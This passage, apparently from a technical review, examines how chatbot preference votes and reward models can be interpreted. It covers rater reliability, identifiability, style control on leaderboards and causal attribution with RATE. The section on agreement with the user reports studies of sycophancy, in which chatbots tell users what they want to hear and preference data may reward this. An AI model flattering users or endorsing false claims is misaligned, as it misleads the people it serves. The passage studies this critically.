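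When no score fits, the model converges to the approximation with the lowest *Kullback-Leibler divergence* it can express. This divergence measures how badly the predicted choice rates match the real ones, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often raters compared each one. So, as with uneven attention, the choice of pairs can change the ranking. In the five-rater example, A would rank first if raters compared A with B three times as often as the other pairs.

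### Careful and careless raters

Fitting a separate model to each rater avoids pooling, but the weights may still not be comparable across raters. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a reliability, $\beta$. It multiplies every difference in reward, as attention does in Xing's model, but it stays the same from pair to pair.

Suppose two raters both give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, but the first is careful ($\beta = 1$) and the second is rushed ($\beta = 0.4$). Separate Bradley-Terry models would give the careful rater weights of 2 and 1 and the rushed rater 0.8 and 0.4, as if she cared less about both. A careful rater with milder preferences would also get 0.8 and 0.4, and no number of votes would distinguish him from the rushed rater.

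An analyst can still compare the ratios of the weights, which are 2 to 1 for both raters, but this works only if haste weakens the response to every feature equally. If a rushed rater can see length at a glance but has no time to check figures, the ratio of that rater's weights will be wrong too.

Shejole and colleagues estimate all raters' reliabilities together by fixing the scale of the rewards and assuming that all raters share the same rewards. In their model, a reliability of 0 marks a "spammer" who clicks at random, and −1 marks an "adversarial" worker. These labels may suit a task with right answers, but if the model were applied to the users who disagree about bullets, it would label half of them adversarial. The votes could not determine which half, because reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves the predictions unchanged.

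### What a split vote can mean

If raters split evenly between two answers, they may belong to two opposed camps, they may all be choosing at random, or they may all see a tie but have no way to report it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. A developer would want to respond differently to each, for example by personalizing the chatbot for opposed camps or averaging out random noise.

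Asking raters about the same pair twice helps separate lasting disagreement from random choice. In the bullets example, two randomly chosen users disagree about a pair 50% of the time, but a user who sees the pair twice contradicts herself only 39% of the time. If everyone chose at random, both figures would be 50%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap measures how much of the disagreement is lasting, provided that raters answer afresh the second time instead of repeating an answer they remember. Letting raters abstain shows which pairs they consider tied.

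Some reward models represent disagreement directly by giving each answer a mean score $r$ and a spread $s$. If scores follow a normal distribution, with cumulative curve $\Phi$, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number changes no prediction. Mild preferences with little disagreement therefore produce the same votes as strong preferences with a lot of it. (A Bradley-Terry model has no separate term for spread, so it can express disagreement only by moving the scores closer together.)

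Their remedy is to collect two *anchor* labels for each answer on its own, recording whether it clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of ratings above each bar. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of ratings place an answer above the low bar and 50% place it above the high one, the answer's mean and spread are both 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. The method needs all raters to put the bars in the same place. Otherwise, a strict rater will seem to disagree with the others about the answer itself. In the paper's experiments on real preference datasets, the anchors came from other reward models and AI judges, so the experiments did not directly measure how much the human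 raters disagreed.

An analyst who wants the average preference can also ask each person to repeat a comparison, estimate the strength of that person's preference from the win rate, and then average the estimates. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two options' averages, so halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats. But most datasets don't contain even a few repeats per person. They note that one release of Arena data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. Their calculation also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy and that the noise level is known.

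*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the average preference from a single anonymous vote per person by also recording how long each vote took. The method assumes that raters gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences produce faster choices. It also assumes that all raters share the same threshold, meaning they are equally careful. Otherwise, a cautious rater's slow choice would be mistaken for a weak preference.

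### Can an analyst recover the groups?

If the analyst suspects hidden groups of raters, she can fit a *mixture*, which estimates each group's size and its own scores. Whether the votes determine these numbers depends partly on how many answers the raters compare. With two groups and four answers, she has to estimate seven numbers (three score gaps per group and one group's share) from only six pairwise win rates. With five answers, she has to estimate nine numbers from ten win rates.

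*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups is identifiable except in a negligible set of cases. According to Fang and colleagues' survey of such models, this result requires at least five answers, with votes on every pair. But *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that some mixtures of two or more groups cannot be identified from pairwise data, however many answers there are.

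The users who disagree about bullets are one of the exceptions. When two equal groups have exactly opposite scores, every pair splits evenly however strongly people feel, so weights of ±1, ±5 and 0 all fit the data. Real groups are unlikely to be exact opposites, but near-opposites would still be very hard to estimate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports simulations in which the fitting procedure usually recovered the true groups but failed when there were many groups with highly correlated scores.

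Pairwise votes also can't be used to tell which tastes go together. Suppose that on average people like answers A, B and C equally, so every pair splits evenly. If tastes for the three are unrelated, each will be the favourite of a third of the raters. If A and B are nearly identical, so that anyone who likes one likes the other, C will be the favourite of half the raters, and A and B of a quarter each. Asking raters to choose among all three answers would distinguish these cases, while pairwise comparisons give 50% in both.

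*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for normally distributed tastes. With three or more options, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise win rates, whereas best-of-three choices determine the averages and correlations up to a choice of scale and zero point. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for datasets with many raters and only a few votes from each. Rankings of three or more answers, even incomplete ones, identify the raters' hidden preferences, but binary comparisons do not.

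Even an analyst who knows exactly what each group wants may be unable to tell which group a rater belongs to. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, consider a population in which half the raters always pick the more helpful answer and half always pick the more honest one. As when estimating the weights on two correlated features, the informative pairs are those on which the two qualities conflict. When helpfulness and honesty correlate at $\rho$, the best possible guess from a single vote is wrong with probability

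$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

The error rate is 25% with no correlation and 43% at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Getting it below 5% takes 4 votes on random pairs in the first case and 15 in the second, even though these raters never make mistakes. Choosing the pairs well makes the task much easier. Kobalczyk and colleagues simulated the two groups with scores from the UltraFeedback dataset and used only pairs on which the groups disagree. After ten votes from a user, their reward model predicted that user's other choices almost as well as a model trained on the user's group alone, while a single model for everyone did no better than chance.

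### Seeing different things or wanting different things

Two raters who choose different answers to a tax question may both want accuracy but disagree about which answer is accurate. A tax table could settle that disagreement. Or they may agree about which answer is accurate, but one of them prefers a shorter answer. Their votes would be the same in both cases.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to separate disagreement about which qualities an answer has from disagreement about how much those qualities matter. They used 21 AI models as judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose the better answer overall and, in separate queries, the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For one pair of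 answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the winner, but all 19 rated the same answer as more specific.

These averages exclude two judges who strongly favored one position on the page, and they count an attribute only when each judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders. That filter removes many close calls, which probably raises agreement. The judges also agreed much less about some of the attributes that matter most. When they chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time. So differences in perception still account for some of the disagreement.

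To measure each judge's priorities, the researchers fitted weights that predict its overall choices from its own attribute comparisons. Refitting on separate halves of a judge's data gave very similar weights (reliability of at least 0.91), but the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. Differences in carelessness can't explain this, because carelessness would shrink all of a judge's weights by the same factor, which leaves the correlation unchanged. When the researchers used the same attribute comparisons for every judge, the correlation was 0.58.

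The common set doesn't fully remove differences in perception, however. If a judge's view of correctness differs from the common set, the judge will get a lower weight on correctness, just as a noisy measure of informativeness lowers the weight on informativeness. The comparisons also record which answer has more of an attribute but not how much more. Two judges with the same priorities could agree that one answer is clearer and the other more detailed, yet choose differently because the gap in clarity looks larger to one of them.

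There is much less evidence about people. Seven human raters judged 23 hand-picked cases, 21 of which the researchers had chosen because AI judges disagreed about them. On those 21, the raters agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. Fitted weights also differ between annotators in Community Alignment, a much larger dataset of human choices. But the weights alone don't reveal whether the annotators want different things or see the answers differently.

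## What have studies of human preference datasets found that raters favour?

Researchers who analysed large collections of chatbot votes have reported that raters favour answers that agree with the user, are long and use a lot of formatting. Almost all of these results are predictive weights fitted to pooled votes. Several changed when someone recorded another feature or looked at another dataset, and the claim about agreement has already changed once in this way.

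### Agreement with the user

Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. For example, a chatbot may praise an argument more warmly when the user says she wrote it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether raters' votes could have encouraged this. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which combines the votes with a prior assumption about the weights. They assumed each weight was probably close to zero, which shrank the estimates much as the lasso does.

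The fitted weights predicted 71.3% of votes on new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, even when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger one. Truthful answers also won more often.

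GPT-4 labelled agreement with users' stated beliefs and agreement with their implied beliefs separately. The estimated weights of these two features were negatively correlated (−0.3), so Sharma and colleagues reasonably reported a combined effect.

GPT-4 answered two questions about agreement, neither of which was about whether the user was right, so an answer would count as agreeing whether it confirmed a correct date or a conspiracy theory. The regression included truthfulness, but GPT-4 could only mark one answer as more truthful or call the two similar. Because this measure is so rough, the weight on agreement can partly reflect raters' preference for correct answers. That weight is also an average over all the claims users made, so it could be positive even if raters penalised agreement with false ones.

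Sharma and colleagues tested false claims more directly in a small experiment with 266 misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers compared an answer that explained the mistake with one that argued persuasively for the misconception. The workers tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They couldn't look anything up, and they had not written the messages they were judging, so a vote for the false answer more likely came from a rater who was misled than from one who enjoyed being flattered.

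### Was the user right?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the votes and recorded what the earlier analysis had left out. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose the best of four answers. A language model identified the claims in each user's messages and classified them as valid, invalid, contested or something else. It also rated how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

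Their main measure is a margin, the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, for example, these percentages were 35.5% and 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
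|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Whether the user is right confounds estimates of how much raters favour agreement. When a user is right, a correct answer will usually agree with her, so raters who want correct answers will appear to want agreement. Suppose that users are right 80% of the time and that raters, who care only about correctness, choose the more agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons when the user is right and 40% when she is wrong. The more agreeable answer then wins overall by $0.8 \times 20 - 0.2 \times 20 = 12$ percentage points.

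If correctness alone explained the margin, it would be negative for invalid claims. In Community Alignment it is negative for invalid moral claims, and it is −7.7 for unsupported claims that users make about themselves. In HH-RLHF the margin for invalid moral claims shrinks but stays positive. In Chatbot Arena it is higher for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach chatbots to flatter. That seems right for the averages, but correctness can't account for the +23.4.

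Chance is unlikely to explain that figure. The researchers show only groups of more than 100 comparisons, and even with 100 the 95% interval would extend about 14 points either way. Misclassification is more plausible. The researchers label each example by its least valid claim, and an Arena example contains 2.5 claims on average, so the invalid claim in a "moral" example may not be the moral one. They also don't adjust the margins for length, tone or anything else that might accompany agreement.

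Arena's voters may also differ from the other raters because they judge replies to their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to imagine that they had written the request. A voter who sincerely holds an invalid moral view would cast the same vote whether she enjoyed having it confirmed or wanted a correct answer and thought the agreeable reply was correct.

The numbers are smaller under a stricter measure, which counts an answer as inappropriately agreeable only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Preferred answers had this fault more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, preferred answers were also 4.1 points less likely to push back when the user was right. Arena's voters therefore seem to avoid needless contradiction more strongly than they reward undeserved agreement.

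All these figures depend on a language model's judgments. The model matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of test cases, but those labels covered only whether agreement was inappropriate. When the researchers had two other language models grade the same pairs, the three often differed on which answer was more agreeable. Agreement between the models was 0.29 to 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall margin was still positive in every dataset, whichever model did the grading.

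The pattern can also change within a dataset. Among Community Alignment's US annotators, the margin was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones, the opposite of what a preference for correctness would produce. The +10.1 figure is imprecise because it comes from only 375 comparisons, or about 125 choices among four answers. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

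### Finding features without choosing them first

An analyst who lists the features in advance can't discover a preference she hasn't thought of. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to look for such preferences. A language model reads pairs of answers and proposes principles that might explain the raters' choices, such as "prefer the answer that gets to the point". The procedure groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests those against the choices and retains the best. These form a short "constitution", which is scored by the percentage of the original choices that a language model reproduces when it follows the principles.

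A constitution is easy to read, but as with Hoffman's regressions, a high score doesn't establish how the raters made their choices.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analyse the answers first and use the votes only at the end. They convert each answer into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* then learns to rebuild these differences from a limited set of features. It uses 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in any one pair.

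These features are only columns of numbers, so they need descriptions. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model uses the description to label 300 other pairs without seeing the feature's values. The researchers keep the description only if these labels correlate significantly with the values.

Finally, they fit a logistic regression for each feature:

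$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the difference between the answers on feature $j$, $\ell$ is the standardized difference in word count, and $\alpha$ is a constant. They convert $\beta_j$ into the average change in win rate when an answer has the feature and length is held fixed. Each regression contains only one feature besides length, so $\beta_j$ can include the effects of other features that tend to accompany feature $j$.

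### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. To see how much the features capture, they used all the features together to predict the votes and scored the predictions by AUC. AUC is the probability that the model gives answer A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same votes reached 0.766.

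The listed features therefore achieve about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing, which is impressive with only four active per pair. Most of the shortfall comes from the embeddings, not the autoencoder, since a regression on the full embeddings would reach only about 0.70. The list omits whatever else the reward model uses, which can distort the weights on the listed features.

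Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they preferred an answer, and the method never used these explanations. A language model checked 5,000 of them against the features active in the same pair of answers and found a match for 60.4%, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Annotators evidently notice many of the differences that the autoencoder finds, but the match doesn't show that those differences decided their votes, because someone looking for a reason would naturally mention some way in which the answers differ.

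The method found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI. It also found some important ones that the other method missed, including Chatbot Arena users' preference for unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues caution that they can't be sure whether any of their features affect people's choices. They add that a model trained on the votes can learn a feature even if it has no such effect.

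### What the answers let raters express

Movva and colleagues distinguish *measurable* preferences from *expressed* ones. A preference is measurable only if the answers within a dataset's pairs differ in the relevant way, and it is expressed if that difference also predicts raters' votes. The first two steps of the method find the measurable preferences without using votes, so a developer can check which preferences a set of answers could measure before paying anyone to rate them.

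PRISM and Community Alignment show how much findings about raters' preferences depend on the answers they compare. Both projects gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 chatbots and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic. Community Alignment asked a single chatbot for four answers with diverse values, and those answers differed mainly in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. PRISM participants may care just as much about budget travel, but we can't tell from their votes if every answer they saw made similar suggestions.

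A preference can also be measurable and expressed yet easy to misread. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, which corresponds to winning about a third of comparisons with answers that didn't emphasize it. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question. Someone who asks for help planning a birthday party, for example, probably wants ideas for games more than advice on compostable plates. Irrelevance is a more likely explanation than a dislike of environmentalism, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

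Irrelevance is a convincing explanation, but it rests on reading examples, which is weaker evidence than a test. To test it, an analyst could fit one weight to questions about the environment and another to all other questions. If irrelevance is the reason, the weight for environmental questions should be close to zero or positive. Without enough of these questions, the votes can't be used to tell whether raters dislike sustainability itself or only irrelevant mentions of it, and a reward model trained on them may penalize sustainability even where the user has asked about it.

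### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva and colleagues compared datasets by having a language model label 10,000 response pairs from each for the same set of features. Several features helped an answer in some datasets and hurt it in others. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage in Arena and the largest disadvantage in PRISM. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and emphasized harms, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured such answers.

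The raters in these datasets had different tasks, and may well have different tastes too. For HH-RLHF's harmful requests, crowdworkers were asked to pick the more harmful answer, and the other one was recorded as preferred. Answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. Chatbot Arena users type whatever they like and vote for the reply they prefer. Refusals there lost 31 points, though many were appropriate responses to toxic requests. The same person could plausibly produce both results by doing both tasks.

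Raters' dislike of refusals might also explain part of Arena's +23.4 margin for invalid moral claims. If one chatbot endorses a user's offensive opinion and the other declines to discuss it, the user may vote for the first because it replied. Comparing only pairs in which both chatbots engage with the claim would test this.

In PRISM, answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points, but answers that declined to express any opinion on a controversial topic lost 14. A neutral tone gained 9. Participants seem to have wanted the chatbot to discuss the topic without taking sides, a preference that a single weight on neutrality would not capture.

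Weights also vary among the annotators of a single dataset. Because Community Alignment records who cast each vote, Movva and colleagues could estimate both the average weight on a feature and how much individual weights vary. Annotators differed most over whether an answer used paragraphs or bullet points. The standard deviation of their weights on this feature was 0.42, nearly twice that of the next most divisive feature. Answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points lost 48 points on average, but by the model's estimate, 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Learning an annotator's own weight on this feature alone from 16 conversations raised AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1%.

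### Formatting in the French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues measured how much the weight on a formatting feature depends on which other features are in the model. They fitted each of five formatting features alone, then all five together, then all five with length and seven measures of language. The figures are changes in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation difference in a feature.

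| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

An analysis of lists alone would show a clear preference for them, but the estimate is no longer statistically significant with everything in the model. The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes because some language measures were missing. This makes little difference, since the formatting-only figure for bold type was +20.4% on the smaller set too. In an otherwise even contest, the first and last figures for bold type correspond to win rates of 56% and 53%.

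The added features barely improved the predictions. The model classified 63.5% of the votes correctly with formatting alone, 63.7% with length added and 64.2% with all the features, all measured on the votes used to fit it. The weight on lists lost three quarters of its remaining size, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. An analyst would therefore have little reason to choose one set of weights over another based on predictive accuracy.

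The largest positive weight in the full model, +16.8%, was on the variety of vocabulary within each stretch of 50 words, rather than on formatting. This measure had almost no correlation with total length. Few voters would say they want a high ratio of distinct words to total words. They may be responding to precise or fluent writing, which nobody measured.

Bold type had a much smaller weight in votes that people cast after several turns of conversation, while the weight on vocabulary hardly changed. This would make sense if bold type attracts people who skim. But users choose whether to continue, so the people and questions in long conversations may differ from those in short ones. The site's data also can't show whether a few enthusiasts produced a pattern. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that visitors vote without an account, so an analyst can't fit separate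 weights to individual people as Movva and colleagues did.

### What controlling for style assumes

Website rankings of chatbots are built from votes like these, so a chatbot can rise by writing longer answers with more formatting. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced *style control* to separate the two influences. They added differences in length, headers, bold type and lists to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots. For length they used

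$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

so that 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) count for much more when the shorter answer has 20 tokens (0.33) than when it has 500 (0.02). Length turned out to matter most. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading chatbots of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the site's default since May 2025. The site later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes.

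Because each chatbot has its own score, the weight on length comes from variation around each chatbot's usual length. The model in effect estimates whether a chatbot does better against the same opponent when its answer is longer than usual. This avoids the common mistake of crediting length for the success of good chatbots that also write long answers. But a chatbot may write more on the questions where it has more to say. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. They call their analysis observational and say they hope to run randomized trials.

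Suppose chatbot P beats chatbot Q in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and that P's longer answers contribute 0.3 of this. Style control would leave P with 0.11, or a win rate of 53%. The better estimate of how P compares on substance is 53% if the extra length is filler, but 60% if it is useful detail, as in the basil answer. The votes and weights could be the same in both cases.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) presents style control as a way to answer the question: "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" The question is fairly clear for bold type, because an editor can remove the asterisks without changing the words, but it is ambiguous for length. An editor could shorten a model's answers by cutting repetition or by cutting facts, and voters would react differently to the two versions. The fitted weight for length reflects whatever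 mix of repetition and facts made some answers longer than others in past votes.

The choice changes the rankings considerably. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting alone, one Mistral model fell from third to 24th. When they controlled for every feature they measured, 36 of 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places. If the adjustment removed only superficial appeal, the new ranking should agree better with independent tests of ability, but comparisons did not show this. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

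### Is length a bias?

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence from several preference datasets that annotators tend to choose the longer answer, though the size of this tendency varies. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones on average, and polite phrases are about equally common in both.

Length and quality are sometimes almost impossible to separate. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated outputs at several intended levels of quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that people judged. Judges chose the better output 66.9% of the time, so they chose the longer one about as often. The researchers then brought back 12 annotators for 300 further judgments, which compared the original excellent output with a new, longer version of the weaker one.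 They point out that even this reversal doesn't isolate length, because rewriting an output to make it longer can also make it better or worse.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, while answers that ranked higher in preference tended to score worse on safety-critical qualities. A positive weight on length would be a poor guide to safety in these cases, but it could still reflect something the judges wanted that the safety ratings would not capture, such as a fuller explanation.

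### More sources, fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied citations, which should matter to careful readers. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where researchers judge chatbot answers to scientific questions, and 169 from ResearchQA, whose annotators have similar expertise. Annotators in both datasets could open the cited sources. The regression included the number of citations, their diversity, the answer's length and the amount of content that the other answer lacked.

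| One standard deviation more of | Change in win rate, SciArena | Change in win rate, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Length | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |

Hou and colleagues summarize this as a preference for more diverse citations but fewer of them. The features have variance inflation factors below 2, so the regression can separate them, but the weight on the number of citations can still be misread. The diversity measure depends on how evenly an answer spreads its citations over its sources. An answer that cites five sources once each is as diverse as one that cites each of them three times, for a total of 15 citations. With diversity held fixed, a higher count can therefore mean more repetition. The researchers who voted may have disliked repeated citations without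 wanting fewer sources.

ResearchQA's annotators also penalized answers by 10.1 points when their citations didn't match their reference lists. This looks like a sensible reaction to sloppy or invented references. But ResearchQA has only 169 votes, so each of its estimates could be off by roughly seven points in either direction.

That uncertainty is too small to explain why length had no clear effect in SciArena and a very large one in ResearchQA. Hou and colleagues suggest that the annotators, procedures and answers all differed. The regressions they fitted also differed. SciArena's answers came from 23 chatbots, and its regression could allow for some being better than others. ResearchQA always compared the same two chatbots, and its regression had no term for which one wrote each answer. If annotators preferred one chatbot for its accuracy or clarity and it also tended to write more,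 the weight on length would partly reflect that accuracy or clarity.

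## Does explaining a reward model explain its raters?

Researchers can study a reward model trained on raters' votes instead of analysing the votes directly. A reward model can score thousands of edited answers in an afternoon, which no rater could do. But it is only a stand-in for the raters, and information can be lost when their preferences are recorded as data, when the model is trained on that data, and when researchers try to explain the model.

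Suppose the rater who judges tax answers by their length supplies all the votes for a reward model. She wants accuracy, but the dataset doesn't record that, and the trained network scores answers partly by bold type, which tends to accompany length. Headers usually appear with bold type, so answers with headers also score higher, and an auditor who notices this reports that raters like headers. A more careful auditor would find that the network's scores depend on bold type, not headers. That would correctly explain the network but not the rater, who doesn't notice bold type.

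### Why one rewrite is not enough

The first auditor went wrong by comparing average scores with and without an attribute. Suppose a reward model takes 2 points off any film review with typos and gives no weight to whether the review is positive. If 60% of negative reviews have typos but only 10% of positive ones do, the positive reviews will score 1 point higher on average.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) instead try to measure the average causal effect of an attribute on the score. A dataset contains only one version of each answer, so they ask a language model to rewrite the answer, changing only that attribute.

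When a language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, it usually changes others too. One test looked at whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. A review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", and the new version scored −5.6. The comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling.

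The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o's next version started with "It" again, had no typos either, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Write $R$ for the score and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ that has the attribute ($w=1$) or lacks it ($w=0$). For an answer that originally had the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

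and for an answer that originally lacked it,

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

RATE averages $\delta$ over all the answers. Averaging over only one of the two groups measures something narrower, such as how much unhelpful answers would gain by becoming helpful. The two groups can give quite different averages.

### When the accidental changes do not cancel

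Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must follow the same pattern whether the rewrite adds the attribute or removes it. They must also add to the score separately, so that the score is $f(w) + g$, where $g$ is the contribution of whatever the rewriting might alter by accident. If $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ after a rewrite, then

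$$E[\delta] = \big(f(1)+\bar g\big) - \big(f(0)+\bar g\big) = f(1)-f(0)$$

A single rewrite leaves a comparison between the original text and its rewritten version. These differ on average in typos and other quirks, so the estimate still includes the effects of those accidental changes.

One of the paper's examples seems to break the first assumption. An answer listed what a degree in criminal justice is able to do for a student. GPT-4o made it negative by changing "able" to "unable", then made it positive again by writing that the degree "prepares you". The negative version scored 0.039 and the positive one 0.109, so this answer contributes 0.070 to the estimated effect of positive sentiment. But the negative version is also presumably false, and the reward model may have scored it lower for that reason. Rewriting twice doesn't remove this error, because the two rewrites still differ in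 truth as well as sentiment.

Other evidence suggests that AI rewrites introduce more errors when they remove an attribute than when they add one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an AI judge rated simple AI rewrites at 9.4 out of 10 on average when they added an attribute and 8.0 when they removed one. These ratings don't show whether the extra errors changed any reward model's scores.

The second assumption fails if the accidental changes alter the effect of the attribute. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a formal tone in clean text and nothing in text with typos. If half the answers in a dataset have typos, the average effect of formality in that dataset is 0.5 points. RATE would estimate it as 1 point, because both rewrites are free of typos.

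### What RATE found

To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words rose, the simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero, while RATE stayed close to it. They also ran a test with a program that scores how positive a review is and should ignore length. They chose the reviews so that the proportion of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the proportion of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. The comparison of averages changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE stayed near zero.

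These tests show that RATE can remove the effects of unintended changes in a rewrite, such as corrected spelling. They are less informative about attributes such as helpfulness, for which nobody knows the true effect. The researchers acknowledge that judging whether a rewrite has changed only the intended attribute is subjective.

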